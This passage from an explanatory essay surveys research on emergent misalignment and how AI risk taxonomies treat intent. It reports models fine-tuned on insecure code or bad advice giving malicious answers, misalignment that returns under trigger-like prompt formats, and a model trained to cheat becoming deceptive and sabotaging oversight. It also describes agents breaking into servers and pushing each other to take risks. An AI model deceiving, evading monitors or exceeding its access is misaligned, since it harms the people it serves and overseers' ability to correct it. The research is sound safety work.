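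Betley and colleagues ran controls to find what caused the effect. In one, the users in the training data asked for the insecure code for educational purposes, and the resulting models didn't show the effect in the original tests. This suggests that the effect depended on the apparent reason for the flawed code as well as the code itself.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment on four models, with secure code as the control. They asked each version eight open-ended questions 30 times and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 100, where higher means better aligned:

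| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| **GPT-4o** | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| **Qwen3** | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| **Qwen3.5** | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on secure code did not make the two OpenAI models worse, so fine-tuning alone can't explain their decline. The Qwen models also got worse after fine-tuning on secure code, so fine-tuning itself probably explains part of their decline. The last Qwen3.5 score is less reliable because only 140 of the 240 answers received a valid score.

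The effect isn't limited to code. Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, produced it by training GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects like health, law and personal finance. A version trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when someone asked how to make money quickly. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 27% of unrelated prompts after training on medical data, 35% after finance and 27% after sports. Fine-tuning may not be necessary. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2026) reports misaligned answers at rates of 1% to 24% with 16 bad examples in the prompt.

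In an experiment closer to the July case, Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks. It didn't become broadly misaligned, but it did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. OpenAI later attributed much of what its agents did at Hugging Face to training that rewarded cheating.

### How robust is the effect?

Not every attempt to reproduce emergent misalignment has worked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Schreiber and Goldstein that found the effect consistently in only two of 12 open-weight models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it sensitive to minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but the length of the answers explained most of the apparent improvement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026)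 compared eight open-weight models and found that the two newest were the least susceptible, although there was no consistent trend by age among the other six.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model give malicious answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. On this account, a model trained on bad answers starts to play a bad character. Costa and Vicente think the fine-tuned models also lose some of their ability to keep characters apart. When these models played a given character, they chose more extreme answers to moral questions and were less consistent across attempts.

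Other explanations don't involve characters. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) argues that models represent the bad training data and harmful behavior in similar ways, so strengthening one also strengthens the other. Removing the training examples closest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examines whether the behavior is "emergent" from the original model's perspective, and also looks at how similarly the model represents different material.

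In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on people's answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and so did the most upvoted, to a lesser extent. The second result is puzzling because it is hard to see a malicious character in a popular chemistry answer.

None of this shows that the models intend harm in the sense that Ward and colleagues define. The experiments mostly score what a model writes, and a model may suggest robbing a bank without having any plan that the robbery would advance. To test for intention, researchers would have to guarantee the harmful outcome and see whether the model stopped recommending the action that would cause it.

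Bad examples can get into a model's training by accident or through sabotage, as with the hospital's warfarin data, and the developer has to repair the model either way. That repair may be harder than it first looked. Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment on their tests, but Dubiński and colleagues found that it could return even after 10,000 good examples if the prompt resembled the original training data. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 25% of the time when asked to format its answers as Python code. The educational control was also less reassuring than it had seemed, because GPT-4.1 misbehaved when a prompt mentioned educational purposes.

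A developer who relied on the standard questions would think these models were fine. To find the problem, she would have to look for the conditions under which it appears, as an attacker would.

### Search matters more than malice

Perhaps, then, people should ask whether a model is searching for a way past a defense instead of whether it is malicious. This suggestion combines ideas from several sources, none of which states it outright. It draws mainly on Qi and colleagues' argument that engineers should prepare for the worst case when an attacker chooses the conditions. Lin and colleagues partly support it by describing complexity as a kind of adversary in safety work, though complexity doesn't search for a way past anything. The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, whom Stokel-Walker interviewed about the July break-in, was struck by how the agent combined several weaknesses and kept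 going, although he thought it had used no wholly new method of hacking.

Suppose a barrier has a weak point that a random action hits once in 10,000 tries. A faulty program that acts at random 100,000 times will get through about ten times, because it learns nothing from a success. An agent that remembers what worked will first get through after about 10,000 tries, and can then use the same route for the remaining 90,000 or so. If it posts the route on a message board, other agents that read it don't have to search.

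If an engineer measured the failure rate as one in 10,000, that figure would be right for the faulty program but badly wrong for the agent. She should remove the weak point, or limit what anyone can do after getting through it, whether or not the agent has a mind.

A defense belongs where the search takes place. The self-driving car that clips cyclists did its searching in the simulator, so the developer should have designed the simulated bumper sensor as if someone would try to fool it. Once the car is on the road with fixed software, it has stopped searching, and the company can estimate how often it will hit a cyclist much as it would for any other defect.

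A program's search becomes adversarial when its options include getting around a safeguard and the program does better by taking them. Searching alone isn't enough, since almost every program searches for something. A navigation app, for example, isn't considered an adversary because it compares routes but can't reopen a closed road. Whether a system meets these conditions depends partly on what people allow it to access and what they reward, so the same model might be an adversary in one setting and not in another.

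Developers may need to prepare for the worst case even when an AI system isn't searching for a way past their safeguards. For example, a chatbot with hidden emergent misalignment isn't doing this when it answers a question about money, but its developer should still look for the prompts that make it misbehave, because users may stumble on them.

Treating a model purely as an adversary would also waste the developer's ability to retrain it, an advantage that a bank doesn't have over robbers. Some of the July agents even refused to take part in the attack. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, combines the two approaches. Under the plan, developers would first try to train a model that doesn't pursue the wrong goals. In case that fails, they would also restrict and monitor what the model can do, treating it as an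 "untrusted insider", like an employee who might be working against the company.

They also warn that if developers use a monitor's alarms to train the model, the model may learn to hide bad behavior instead of giving it up. Training would then amount to a search for a way past the monitor, even if the model had never tried to deceive anyone.

### Two taxonomies that record intent

Shah and colleagues allow an AI system to be the adversary. They sort the risks of severe harm into four areas, according to what drives each one and which defenses are likely to help:

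- **Misuse:** a user deliberately has the system cause harm, against the developer's wishes. The user is the adversary.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that the developer didn't intend. The AI is the adversary.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without realizing it, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line that it doesn't know needs maintenance. There is no adversary, only a complicated world.
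- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the way many people, organizations or AI systems interact, and fixing any one of them wouldn't have prevented it.

The line between misalignment and mistakes depends on what the system knows, and Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" very broadly. The term covers a model with an "instinctive" bias, and even one that training has taught to believe a harmful action is good. They don't require the model to hide what it is doing. A model could therefore count as an adversary under this definition without malice.

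The break-in fits misalignment best, since many of the agents wrote that they were going too far. It is also partly structural, because agents used the message board to press each other to take risks. Shah and colleagues expect such overlaps and say their areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. In these cases, they would mostly combine the defenses from each area.

The other taxonomy is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of 1,725 risks that Slattery and colleagues built. *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the December 2025 version added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories. The repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* lists three possible causes (a human, an AI system, or something else or unclear) and three codes for intent (intentional, unintentional or unspecified).

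Because the database counts any expected result of pursuing a goal as intentional, a literal reading includes side effects that the system foresaw. The three definitions therefore disagree about an agent that breaks into a server to pass a test, knowing that its developer wouldn't approve:

| What happens | Ward and colleagues | MIT | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The agent gets into the server** | Intended | Intentional | Misalignment |
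| **The company has to rebuild its servers, as the agent expected** | Not intended | Intentional | Misalignment |
| **The agent crashes another customer's website without realizing it** | Not intended | Unintentional | Mistake |

All three treat the access as deliberate and the crashed website as an accident. They differ on the rebuilding, which the agent expected but had no use for.

The MIT figures on intent therefore don't measure malice. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, an older count of reported incidents, classed 51% of them as intentionally caused, compared with 35% of the risks that Slattery and colleagues could classify. People caused many of those incidents. In one group of 426, 329 involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. But a break-in by an AI agent would get the same "intentional" code as a scam, and only the separate entry for the cause would show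 that no person had intended it.
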